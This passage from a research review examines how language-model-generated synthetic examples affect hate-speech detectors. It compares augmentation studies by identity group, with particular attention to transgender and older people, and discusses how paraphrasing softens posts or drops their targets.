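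The model then paraphrased each sentence twice, once into a toxic version and once into a harmless one, often with a different target. Brito and colleagues discarded the results that named no group on the list, about 8% of the total. Finally, they repeated the first stage, drawing examples from the enlarged collection. They ended up with 50,074 sentences about the nine groups, plus 3,200 about no group in particular.

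The gain in coverage is large by count. *TuPy-E*, a merged collection of 43,668 Portuguese social media comments, has 57 examples of ageism, while Brito and colleagues' dataset has 2,276 toxic sentences about older people. But none of the 160 starting sentences was about older people, so the dataset's content about them comes from GPT-4o mini's general knowledge and from patterns of hostility to Black people and women.

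### Fine-tuning a generator on seed data

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on the seed data until it writes similar posts by itself, which goes further than showing it a few examples. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on five English datasets. They trained one copy on each dataset's hateful posts and another on its harmless posts, ten copies in all, and had each copy generate short texts without further instruction.

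Since a generator trained on hateful posts doesn't always write hateful ones, Wullach and colleagues also trained a BERT detector on the same labelled posts and used it as a filter. They kept a text meant to be hateful only if the detector's confidence that it was hateful was above 0.7, which removed about two thirds of these texts. They then added up to 240,000 texts to each dataset, half hateful and half harmless.

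In this set-up, the developer could not control which groups the generated texts targeted. The generator reproduced whatever groups its seed data covered, probably in roughly the same proportions. If 1% of a dataset's hateful posts attacked transgender people, about 1% of the 120,000 new hateful texts, or 1,200, would too, but the generator would have learned to write them from very few originals.

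Casula and Tonelli dealt with this by including the target category in the generator's training text, so that they could later ask for a particular category. They note that fine-tuning should produce text closer in style to real posts than generating from a few examples does. That is a drawback if the aim is more variety, and fine-tuning also takes more computing time.

### From 1,000 posts to 31,000

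Casula and Tonelli's experiment combines these steps. To imitate a developer with little data, they drew 1,000 posts at random from Measuring Hate Speech, of which about 260 would be hateful. They repeated the procedure with five different draws.

The researchers compared four generators, each with and without fine-tuning and with and without a specified target category, for a total of 16 settings. In each of five draws, each generator wrote 50,000 hateful posts and 50,000 harmless ones per setting, or eight million texts in all. When they specified a category, the researchers asked for equal shares of gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion, disability and age, or about 7,140 posts per category and label. Without fine-tuning, they gave the generator three seed posts with the right label, and with the right category if they had specified one.

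Casula and Tonelli filtered the generated texts with a detector they had trained on the same 1,000 posts, keeping a text only if the detector's label matched the one requested. They aimed to keep 15,000 texts per label, which would add 30,000 synthetic posts to the 1,000 real ones. They generated 100,000 because Wullach and colleagues had kept about a third of theirs.

Six of the 16 settings supplied the full 15,000 hateful posts, and seven supplied between 10,000 and 14,000. The other three were left with only 300 to 500, at most 1% of the hateful posts generated. Spread evenly over seven categories, 300 posts would be about 43 each. Even in three of the six settings that reached 15,000, annotators judged none of the texts they sampled to be realistic.

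The filter also weakens the method for the groups the method is meant to help. It uses the same seed data as the unaugmented detector, which did much worse on age and religion than on sexuality. A filter that misses much of the hate against older people will discard many good examples of it and keep those most like the hate it already recognises. Generating an equal share of texts for each group therefore doesn't guarantee equal shares after filtering, and Casula and Tonelli report only the total number of hateful posts kept.

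Their categories are also broad, so a request for hateful posts about gender could produce 7,140 posts about women and none about transgender people. When Casula and Tonelli repeated the experiment in 2025 with a larger generator, Llama 3.1 8B, they used the same seven categories and left subgroups such as trans women for future work. The larger model did avoid the near-empty results, with between 6,000 and 15,000 hateful posts kept in every setting.

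### Writing in the voices of many speakers

A model tends to give similar answers when it gets the same request thousands of times, so *PersonaHate*, published in November 2026, varies the imagined speaker. Zhang and colleagues collected descriptions of people that GPT-4o had inferred from hateful posts on the politics board of the forum 4chan, and had about 257,000 left after removing near-duplicates. They added 200,000 general descriptions from a public collection.

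They then chose 2,285 descriptions that were as different from one another as possible. Each description i has a vector e_i that represents its meaning, and at every step the program adds the description that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen:

next choice = the i that maximises min_j (1 − e_i · e_j)

A random sample would have contained many similar political commentators, because there are so many of them in the pool.

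Zhang and colleagues sent each of eight language models 155,380 requests, one for every combination of 2,285 speakers, 34 groups and two attitudes, positive or negative. Some models declined far more often than others, and the share of requests that produced usable text ranged from 12% to 99% across models. In total, 791,283 of about 1.24 million requests produced usable text.

Using several models seems to have added variety. The model with the fewest usable texts wrote 2.4% of them but accounted for 5.8% of the range of content, by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Speaker descriptions also added variety, raising the average distance between texts from 0.42 to 0.58 in a comparison using GPT-4o mini. Descriptions from 4chan led to hateful text more often, while general ones led to a wider vocabulary. The size of the difference in hate rates is unclear. For GPT-4o mini's texts, the paper gives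 rates of 21.3% with 4chan descriptions and 6.8% with general ones, but elsewhere it gives 3.6% for all of that model's texts, which is lower than either.

### Labels by vote

ToxiGen takes its training labels from the request, so a text that GPT-3 wrote from toxic examples counts as toxic. Casula and Tonelli require a detector's label to match the requested one. Zhang and colleagues ignore the request when they assign a label. This matters because half of their requests were for text with a negative attitude, and many negative opinions about a group are not hate speech.

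Six automated judges, four general-purpose language models and two moderation tools, labelled every text. Zhang and colleagues labelled a text hateful if at least four judges did, which was true of 109,788 texts, or 13.9%. They chose this threshold by testing the judges on HateXplain, where four votes gave an F1 of 82.1, compared with 79.4 for three, 80.4 for five and 45.1 for all six. The best single judges scored 81.8, only slightly below the four-vote threshold.

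This procedure is reasonable, but all four general-purpose judges had also written some of the texts, so the writing and the labelling aren't independent. HateXplain has no labels for transgender or disabled people, so the test doesn't show whether four votes is the right threshold for those groups.

The harmless label is also fairly loose. A text with two or three votes for "hateful" is still labelled harmless, and about one in eight texts labelled harmless have that many. If many of these texts are hateful, a detector trained on them will learn to miss similar posts.

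The yields for the six gender subgroups show how much the vote changes an even starting point.

| Group | Usable texts | Labelled hateful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24,870 | 4,931 | 19.8% |
| Transgender women | 22,659 | 3,915 | 17.3% |
| Transgender men | 23,053 | 3,663 | 15.9% |
| Transgender people (unspecified) | 23,170 | 1,744 | 7.5% |
| Non-binary people | 25,318 | 1,338 | 5.3% |
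| Men | 25,961 | 1,166 | 4.5% |

The models received the same number of requests for each group, but hateful texts about women outnumbered those about men by more than four to one. Across all 34 groups, the share judged hateful ranged from 3.5% for atheists to 27.0% for Jews. These differences may partly reflect what the models learned about who gets attacked and partly what the judges count as hate.

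Zhang and colleagues finally balanced the data by taking up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group. Only atheists and straight people had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts, and for each of them the set includes an equal number of harmless ones. The balanced set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, including 3,000 hateful and 3,000 harmless texts about transgender people. It leaves out age, so it can't fill a gap in coverage of older people.

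### Why harmless examples matter

Synthetic data for a missing group needs harmless posts as well as hateful ones. Suppose a dataset has 20 posts about transgender people, half of them hateful, and a developer adds 1,000 synthetic attacks. Now 1,010 of the 1,020 posts are hateful. A detector that flags every post with the word "transgender" would be right on 99% of these posts, so training pushes it towards identity-term bias. Adding 1,000 harmless posts as well brings the hateful share back to 50%, and the word alone no longer predicts the label.

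Existing datasets already lean toward hostile mentions of minority groups. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a finding that more than 93% of the mentions of Jews in one social media dataset are toxic. Brito and colleagues criticize Portuguese datasets for recording hostile mentions of minorities but not neutral or supportive ones. Synthetic data can have the same imbalance. Marchiori Manerba (2021), in *Synthetic Datasets for Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems*, released 4,423 hateful and 1,200 harmless samples about sexism, but 220 hateful and no harmless ones about ableism. Researchers can use the ableism samples to test whether a detector misses attacks on disabled people, but not whether it flags disabled people for talking about their own lives.

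The harmless examples should also be hard to classify. If every harmless post about trans people is cheerful praise, a detector can separate hateful from harmless posts by tone and may still flag an angry post by a trans person about discrimination. Brito and colleagues' paraphrasing helps because it turns toxic sentences into harmless ones that keep some of the vocabulary. Their annotators also had to separate reported prejudice from criticism of it. For example, a sentence that only repeats a relative's racist opinion counts as toxic, while one that also rejects the opinion counts as harmless.

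Filtering synthetic posts with a hate-speech detector can remove the harmless examples needed to correct identity-term bias. A biased detector classifies some harmless posts about a group as hate, and the filter discards them because that classification doesn't match the requested label. The remaining harmless posts are ones the detector already classifies correctly, so they do little to correct the bias. Brito and colleagues kept the labels from the generation stage instead of filtering with a detector. Three native speakers relabelled about a tenth of the sentences without seeing those labels and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels. A similar share of the labels on the unchecked sentences is probably wrong.

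## Do synthetic examples improve detection for the groups they are meant to help?

Synthetic examples usually improve detection, including for groups with few examples in existing datasets, but much of the gain seems to come from having more training text of any kind. In the most detailed experiments, detectors improved at least as much from small automated edits to existing posts as from new posts written by a language model. Scores on HateCheck's template sentences about transgender people rose a lot, but none of the studies below measured a gain on real comments about this group.

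### Edited posts against generated ones

Casula and Tonelli give the fullest results by category. They added up to 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones from Measuring Hate Speech, and they also trained a detector on the 1,000 real posts repeated until there were 31,000. The table shows how many points out of 100 each approach added to hate F1, compared with training on the 1,000 real posts alone.

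| Category | Posts repeated | Word-level augmentation | Generated text, best of 24 settings | Word-level plus generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +1.7 | +5.2 | +4.7 | +6.0 |
| Race | +4.4 | +7.5 | +7.2 | +8.2 |
| Origin | +7.1 | +8.5 | +8.1 | +9.9 |
| Sexuality | +3.1 | +5.0 | +4.5 | +5.9 |
| Religion | +8.6 | +11.6 | +10.4 | +14.3 |
| Disability | +3.4 | +10.1 | +9.3 | +11.0 |
| Age | +1.0 | +4.4 | +7.5 | +4.3 |

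Word-level augmentation beat all 24 language-model settings in every category except age. For age, the rarest category, 14 of the 24 settings did better than word-level augmentation. The best one led by three points, but the standard deviation between runs was eight points for that setting and six for word-level augmentation. That is too much variation to conclude that generated text is better for older people.

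Newer generators slightly narrowed the gap between generated text and word-level augmentation, which had a hate F1 of 0.714 across all categories. The best score with generated text alone was 0.700 in the 2024 experiments, whose largest generator had 1.3 billion parameters, and rose to 0.709 in 2025, when Casula and Tonelli added Llama 3.1 8B.

Mixing the two kinds of text sometimes worked better than using either alone. The last column shows the best of 16 mixtures, in which half the synthetic posts were edited and half were written by T5, a small language model. This mixture differed significantly from word-level augmentation alone for gender, sexuality and religion, at the looser of the study's two significance thresholds. But ten of the 16 mixtures scored slightly lower overall than word-level augmentation alone.

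The first column suggests that part of every gain did not come from new content. Repeating the posts added no information, yet it produced most of the gain for origin and religion. One likely reason is that the detector trained on 1,000 posts was undertrained. With batches of 16 posts, its weights were updated about 310 times, compared with at least 5,800 times for the detectors trained on 31,000 posts. The result for repeated posts is a little odd, though, because hate F1 rose in all seven categories but barely changed overall (0.652 to 0.653).

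### Transgender people and the other HateCheck groups

HateCheck has a separate score for transgender people, unlike the categories above. The table shows hate F1 with the standard deviation across runs.

| Group | 1,000 posts only | Word-level augmentation | Word-level plus generated text, best mixture | Generated text alone, best of 24 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans people | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 0.24 ± 0.11 |
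| Women | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| Gay people | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.13 |
| Black people | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.13 |
| Disabled people | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.28 ± 0.12 |
| Muslims | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |
| Immigrants | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 0.29 ± 0.05 |

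If most of the detector's flags were correct, it caught about 5% of the hateful cases about trans people at an F1 of 0.10 and about a third at 0.49. The score for trans people rose from the lowest of the seven groups to the fourth highest. The gap between groups still widened, from 15 points to 24, because the scores for Black people, gay people and Muslims rose more than those for women and immigrants.

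The further increase from 0.49 to 0.53 is weak evidence that generated text helped. It is smaller than the variation between runs, Casula and Tonelli did not find it statistically significant, and it comes from the best of 16 mixtures. The other 15 all did worse for trans people than word-level augmentation alone, with scores as low as 0.26, and the average across all 16 was 0.38.

A developer would have had trouble picking the winning mixture in advance. It used text from OPT, a language model released in 2022, and had the lowest overall hate F1 of the 16 on real comments from Measuring Hate Speech. Choosing by performance on those comments would have led to a T5 mixture that scored only 0.30 for trans people on HateCheck, much lower than word-level augmentation.

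The OPT text probably also taught the detector little about attacks on trans people. Only about 500 of the hateful posts that OPT generated in this setting passed the filter. If these were spread evenly over seven categories, about 70 were on gender, and some or all of those may have been about women.

Generated text alone did much worse than edited posts. For trans people its best score was 0.24, and five of the 24 settings scored below the detector trained on 1,000 posts. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest generator, reached only 0.21. Specifying a category for the generator helped a little. It raised the detector's score for trans people in 10 of 12 matched pairs of settings, and the average gain over all 12 pairs was about four points.

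### Why would shuffling words help trans people?

Word-level augmentation can't add facts or stereotypes about any group, so something else must explain the jump from 0.10 to 0.49. Casula and Tonelli suggest that small changes to wording make a detector more robust, especially on hateful posts. The balance of the training data may matter too. About a quarter of the original 1,000 posts were hateful, compared with half of the edited ones. A detector trained on a larger share of hateful posts tends to flag more readily, and because about 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, flagging more cases tends to raise F1. A program that flagged every case would score about 0.82, well above any detector in the table.

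These explanations have different implications for trans people. A more robust detector would catch more attacks without many more false alarms, while one that merely flags more readily would also flag more harmless posts. F1 for hateful cases doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and Casula and Tonelli don't report how often each detector flagged harmless sentences about trans people. They also don't report HateCheck scores for the detector trained on repeated posts, which would show the effect of longer training alone.

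### A small model and twelve weak groups

Zhang and colleagues tested whether examples about a specific group improve detection for that group. For each of the twelve groups on which the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B had done poorly, they trained a separate detector on roughly 2,000 PersonaHate texts about that group. They also trained one detector on the full set of about 67,000 texts, which covers 34 groups. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, on HateBenchSet's texts about each group.

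| Group | Untrained | Trained on that group | Trained on all 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Physically disabled people | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Migrant workers | 33.2 | 69.2 | 84.3 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Cognitively disabled people | 17.6 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
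| Black people | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| White people | 30.4 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| **Average** | **28.1** | **55.6** | **79.9** |

Examples about one group nearly doubled the average score, but barely raised the scores for men and Christians. The average of 55.6 is still poor, because 46% of HateBenchSet is hateful and a program that flagged every example as hateful would score about 63.

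Training on all 34 groups did better than training on a single group for every group in the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patterns learned from one group help with others. That is plausible, but the full set is about 34 times larger than each single-group set, so size could explain much of the improvement. A fairer comparison would train the model on 2,000 texts spread over all 34 groups and test it on the same twelve groups.

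The choice of groups is also puzzling. Before training, Qwen's overall F1 on HateBenchSet was 24.6, below the 28.1 average for the twelve supposedly weak groups. If both figures come from the same set-up, the model probably did worse on average on the other 22 groups, which include the transgender ones. The absence of transgender groups from the list therefore doesn't show that the untrained model handled them well.

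### Gains shrink on text that people wrote

HateBenchSet is machine-written and covers the same 34 groups as PersonaHate, so it closely resembles the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on three human-written datasets, where the results were much weaker. The table shows how F1 changed after they trained existing detectors further on PersonaHate.

| Detector | HateBenchSet (machine-written) | HateXplain | Davidson tweets | Measuring Hate Speech |
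|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +1.5 | +5.4 | −1.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | −3.2 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | +2.4 | −6.2 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 | +7.8 | +8.2 | +7.2 |

The first four detectors had already been trained on posts labelled for toxicity or hate. On average, they gained 8.3 points on the machine-written test but only about half a point on the human-written tests, where five of their twelve scores fell. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost the most, on the Davidson tweets. Its developers trained it on 13 English datasets, and if those included the Davidson tweets, its starting score there would have been unusually high.

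Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, gained seven or eight points on every dataset. The smaller general-purpose models gained far more, though they started from very low scores. Synthetic data therefore seems most useful to developers who start without a specialised detector. DeBERTa-v3, a general language model, reached an F1 of 70.9 on Measuring Hate Speech after fine-tuning only on PersonaHate, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's 70.1 without fine-tuning.

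All of these are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether detection improved for transgender, disabled or older people.

### Varying the number of groups at a fixed size

To separate the effect of group coverage from that of dataset size, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on 2,000 or 10,000 synthetic texts, varying how many groups the texts covered and how many language models wrote them. They averaged F1 over the four test datasets, but their table and their discussion of it give different scores.

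| Training texts | Groups | Generating models | Average F1 in the table | Average F1 in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 72.4 | 69.1 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.4 | 76.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' table and discussion give different gains from covering more identity groups. The table is probably the better guide, because it matches the gains they report in their significance tests. In the table, going from one group to 34 adds 1.8 points with 2,000 texts, and going from five to 34 adds 2.3 points with 10,000. Using eight generating models instead of one adds more, 6.3 points at the smaller size and 4.0 at the larger. In the discussion, the extra groups add 0.4 points at the smaller size and 6.7 at the larger.

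Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, with a p-value of 0.009. That figure matches the difference between 2,000 texts about one group (64.5) and 10,000 texts about 34 groups (74.7), all written by the same model. The gain therefore appears to reflect both wider coverage and five times as much data. In the fixed-size comparisons, the effect of coverage is about two points.

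Even that effect is inconsistent. At 2,000 texts, adding groups raised F1 by 4.5 points on the Davidson tweets and 2.8 on Measuring Hate Speech, but lowered it by 1.8 on HateXplain. In a separate comparison, where the data grew along with the number of groups, the score fell from 76.4 with 10,000 texts about five groups to 74.3 with 20,000 texts about ten. It then rose to 75.6 with 34,000 texts about 17 groups and 77.6 with the full set of 67,000 texts about all 34.

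Zhang and colleagues give no scores by group for these experiments, so it isn't clear whether the groups they added benefited.

### Ageism and other newly emerging targets

The clearest sign that synthetic examples can fill a gap in coverage comes from work on ageism. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts, half of them hateful, about the six topics in New-Wave Hate and trained three detectors on them. If they split the texts evenly, each topic got about 90, only 45 of them hateful.

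| Detector | Ageism before | Ageism after | Anti-Asian hate before | Anti-Asian hate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 40.0 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 42.5 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 83.8 |

The two detectors already trained on hate-speech datasets gained 14 and 19 points on ageism, which those datasets rarely cover, but only two or three on anti-Asian hate. This is the expected pattern if missing examples had limited their performance. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, gained about the same on both.

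After training, all three detectors did better on ageism than GPT-4o-mini, which had the best score (52.1) of the untrained commercial systems. Llama 3.1 8B also had a higher overall F1 on the six topics, 76.7 against GPT-4o-mini's 69.8, but was slightly behind on anti-Asian hate. The comparison favours the trained detectors, since the commercial systems had no examples to learn from and may have used a definition of hate speech that leaves out age. Adding age to their instructions might have closed part of the gap without any training.

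All three detectors still performed worst on ageism out of the six topics, possibly in part because of how the training texts were labelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six automated judges for PersonaHate, caught only 3% of the ageist posts in New-Wave Hate. If Zhang and colleagues used the same judges for the new texts, four of the other five usually had to agree before an ageist text counted as hateful, so the training examples are probably skewed towards blatant abuse. The study also had no control detector trained on 540 texts about other topics, and the doubts about how the researchers computed F1 on this dataset apply here too.

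### Paraphrases do worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data

In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrasing with much more seed data. They had three language models, all since superseded, rewrite about 30,000 training posts from Measuring Hate Speech, and trained the classifier RoBERTa Large on the results. They tested it on other comments from the same corpus and on two outside datasets, HateCheck and a set of tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election that annotators had labelled for offensiveness. The table shows macro-F1 with paraphrases by Mixtral 8x7B, one of the three models.

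| Training data | Measuring Hate Speech (familiar) | Tweets on three topics (unfamiliar) | HateCheck (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Paraphrases only, filtered | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Originals plus paraphrases | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |
| Originals plus filtered paraphrases | 0.813 | 0.527 | 0.455 |

Training on paraphrases alone lowered the score on familiar comments by 6 points and raised it on the two unfamiliar sets by 18 and 28 points. Adding the paraphrases to the original posts kept the score on familiar comments level and raised it on the unfamiliar sets by 9 and 23 points. The other two generators gave similar results, as did two smaller classifiers, except that the smaller classifiers scored about a point lower on familiar comments when trained on the originals plus unfiltered paraphrases.

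Macro-F1 counts harmless cases as well as hateful ones, so the HateCheck gain isn't just the result of flagging more. A program that flagged every HateCheck case would score about 0.41. The gain on the tweets is harder to interpret because annotators labelled them for offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech. A detector that had become too quick to call rude tweets hateful would be marked correct for doing so.

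Filtering the paraphrases removed nearly all of their benefit. Of those that passed a classifier trained on the original posts, 2% to 4% were hateful, compared with 26% of the originals. A detector trained on the filtered paraphrases did about as well on familiar comments as one trained on the originals, and about as badly on HateCheck. Casula and colleagues suggest that the classifier had overfitted to the original data and rejected texts that differed too much from it. Those texts seem to have been the most useful for new situations.

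That may help explain why generated text did so poorly on HateCheck in Casula and Tonelli's experiments, where every generated post had to pass a filter trained on only 1,000 posts. They did not test the generated posts without the filter, so this explanation is a guess.

None of these results are broken down by group, so it is unclear which of HateCheck's seven groups contributed to the rise in scores.

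### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the studies is the amount of seed data. Wullach and colleagues (2021) started with datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 labelled posts and found consistent gains from text generated by GPT-2. Adding 240,000 generated texts produced average relative gains in hate F1 of 10% for BERT, 13% for RoBERTa and 3% for ALBERT, a lighter version of BERT, mostly from better recall. In the larger datasets, their generators and the classifiers that filtered the output learned from thousands of hateful posts, while Casula and Tonelli's learned from about 260.

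Wullach and colleagues found that 10,000 generated texts helped more than up to 80,000 human-labelled posts from other datasets. However, those posts covered different topics and were mostly harmless, whereas half of the generated texts were hateful. The main results don't include a comparison with word-level augmentation, so we can't tell from them whether a language model was necessary. They are also reported for whole datasets, not for individual identity groups.

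Generator quality seems to matter less than one might expect. In Casula and Tonelli's 2024 experiments, one of the two best sets of generated text came from a T5 setting, and annotators judged none of its sampled posts realistic. If unrealistic posts can raise scores as much as realistic ones, detectors can't be learning much about particular groups from the content of those posts. Using a bigger generator also barely changed the result. However, Zhang and colleagues got a clear gain from mixing text from eight models, probably because each writes in a different style.

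The choice of comparison also explains much of the difference in results. Casula and Tonelli compared generated text with simpler alternatives and found little advantage. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared trained detectors with untrained ones, which leaves more room for improvement, and their largest gains came on a test set that resembled the training data. Both findings could easily hold for the same detector.

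Some of the disagreement seems to come from how scores are averaged. Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT on posts in which they had swapped one group's name for another. They report an F1 of 0.79 for swaps made with a dictionary or a likelihood filter, 0.61 for swaps made by a language model, and 0.75 without swaps. The 0.61 seems to have been averaged differently from the other figures. The detector sorts posts into four classes, and a plain average of its F1 scores for those classes is between 0.61 and 0.63 for all four swapping methods and for the detector trained without swaps. By that measure, the language model's swaps did about as well as the others, and no method helped much. All four methods made the detector better at recognising offensive posts but worse, in some cases only slightly, at recognising violent ones, which were very rare.

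### What the studies show for transgender people

The evidence for transgender people comes from HateCheck's 421 cases and from detectors that started from 1,000 posts. Word-level augmentation raised the score substantially, but adding generated text gave no reliable further gain. Naming the category, gender, in the generator's prompt helped slightly, but the researchers never asked for posts specifically about trans people.

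The closest result for trans people on real comments is the gain of five or six points for gender as a whole. Women are a large part of that category, so the score could rise that much even if the detector had not improved on trans people. The corpus already has subgroup labels, so the same experiment could produce separate scores for trans people without new labelling.

PersonaHate has the most training texts about transgender people, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well any detector trained on it did on the transgender groups. HateBenchSet has enough texts about these groups for a reasonable estimate. Neither they nor Casula and Tonelli report how often an augmented detector flagged harmless posts about trans people, so a detector that caught more attacks could also have silenced more of the people it was meant to protect.

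## What gets lost or distorted when a model writes the examples?

Generated examples can be flawed even when they raise a detector's score. People who read samples of generated text found hateful posts that had become harmless, posts that no longer mentioned the group they had been about, and texts about a different group from the one requested. Some of these faults could raise a detector's score on one test while making it worse for the people it is meant to protect.

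### Paraphrasing makes hateful posts harmless

Casula and colleagues did the closest reading of generated text. They had three models paraphrase posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and two annotators with experience of hate speech and machine-written text read 3,000 of the paraphrases, 1,000 from each model. Half came from posts labelled hateful in the corpus and half from posts labelled harmless. The annotators labelled each paraphrase under the corpus's guidelines, and the researchers compared that label with the original post's.

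When models paraphrased the posts, almost half of the labels changed, mostly from hateful to harmless. Only half of the posts were originally hateful, so the models probably made most of the hateful ones harmless. They also made hostile posts oddly polite. One original told someone, with a swear word, to stop their "queer feminist" nonsense, and its paraphrase asked them to "kindly halt this conduct".

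Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly responsible for the softening. It can't be the only cause, because the two Mistral models, which have no official moderation features, softened posts only slightly less than Llama 2, which has them. A few posts became more hateful when paraphrased. Some of these were sarcastic, such as one mocking the idea that brown people who defend their homes are barbaric. The paraphrase turned it into a sincere claim that they are savage.

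The two specialists who labelled the paraphrases did not relabel the originals, so some of the changes may reflect their disagreement with the crowd workers who labelled the corpus. The specialists' agreement with each other was only moderately high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect). If such disagreement were the main cause, though, the changes should have been more evenly split between the two directions.

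The softening matters because a paraphrase keeps the original post's label. About 26% of the posts in the full training set were hateful. If paraphrasing made 70% of those harmless (a hypothetical figure, but one that fits the results), about 18% of all training examples would be harmless text labelled as hate.

Some of the mislabelled texts are refusals or descriptions of the original post rather than paraphrases. They made up 14% of Llama 2's outputs, 11% of Mistral 7B's and 5% of Mixtral's, and they keep the post's label unless a filter removes them. The words most typical of Llama 2's "hateful" examples include "offensive", "derogatory" and "respectful", which seem to come from the model objecting to the post. A detector trained on these examples could learn to classify objections to hate as hate, as older detectors did on HateCheck.

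### The group disappears from the post

The same annotators recorded which of the seven identity categories each paraphrase was about. More than a third of the paraphrases were no longer about the group or groups in the original. The losses were largest for gender, race and sexuality, and smaller for religion and disability. Casula and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on the most common targets of hate, so it has less effect on how the models treat the others.

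If so, paraphrasing reduces coverage most in the categories that datasets cover best. This doesn't help transgender people, who are counted under gender, even if it makes the categories more balanced. The annotation was also too coarse to show what happened to posts about them. A post about transgender women that became a post about women in general would still count as keeping its category, so the true loss for subgroups is probably higher than the reported one.

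Posts about several identities fared worse. More than half of those that had mentioned two or more categories ended up with one or none. An attack on a Black woman might become an attack on a woman, or on nobody in particular. Black women were already among the groups that detectors served worst in Shah and colleagues' tests. Generating new text doesn't automatically solve the problem, since each of PersonaHate's requests names a single group.

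### How neutral names become evidence of hate

Casula and colleagues also listed the ten words most strongly associated with the hateful label in each category, before and after paraphrasing. In the original posts, the lists for gender, race, sexuality and disability consist mostly of slurs and swearing. In Mixtral's paraphrases, the slurs are gone from every list. The top words for gender are "woman" and "women", the top word for sexuality is "homosexual", and the list for disability includes "impaired" and "intellectually". The list for religion changed less, because words such as "jews" and "muslim" were already on it.

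A detector learns which words tend to appear in hateful posts. Suppose a training set has 500 attacks on gay people, of which 400 use a slur and 100 use the word "gay", along with 400 harmless posts that contain "gay". Of the 500 posts with that word, 20% are hateful. If a paraphrasing model replaces every slur with "gay" and nothing else changes, 500 of the 900 posts with the word are hateful, or 56%. The detector may then score posts as more hateful for containing "gay", although the word's ordinary use hasn't changed. It also no longer sees the slurs, which are much better evidence of hate.

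Casula and colleagues warn of this risk but left measuring its effect on real use for later work. Their scores don't show how often the new detectors flagged harmless posts that name a group. The same substitution might partly explain why paraphrases raised scores so much on HateCheck, where most attacks use neutral names. Training on both the originals and the paraphrases should reduce the risk, because the slurs stay in the data.

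Generating posts from scratch can similarly make detectors rely more on identity terms, as Casula and Tonelli acknowledge. To counter this, they requested harmless posts about every category. This only works if those posts are about the category requested.

### Requesting a group doesn't guarantee a text about it

Casula and Tonelli had two annotators check 70 generated texts from each of their settings. All the texts had already passed the filter, which compares labels but not groups. For settings that gave the generator a category, the annotators judged whether the text was hateful or harmless as requested, whether it was about the right category, and whether a person could plausibly have written it. The table covers these settings in the 2025 version of the experiment.

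| Generator | Fine-tuned on seed data: right category | Given three examples: right category | Right label, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 53% | 98%, 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66% | 61% | 87%, 89% |
| OPT | 63% | 39% | 93%, 90% |
| OPT-IML | 53% | 57% | 96%, 90% |
| T5 | 59% | Not assessable | 83%, not assessable |
| Flan-T5 | 66% | 36% | 94%, 89% |

The generators got the label right far more often than the category, which was right in about 57% of texts on average. Even the lowest rate, 36%, is well above the 14% or so that a generator would get by always writing about one group, since the requests were spread evenly over seven categories. Each setting had 70 texts, so its rate could be off by about 11 points. In one setting, T5's texts were all nonsense, so nobody could assign them a category.

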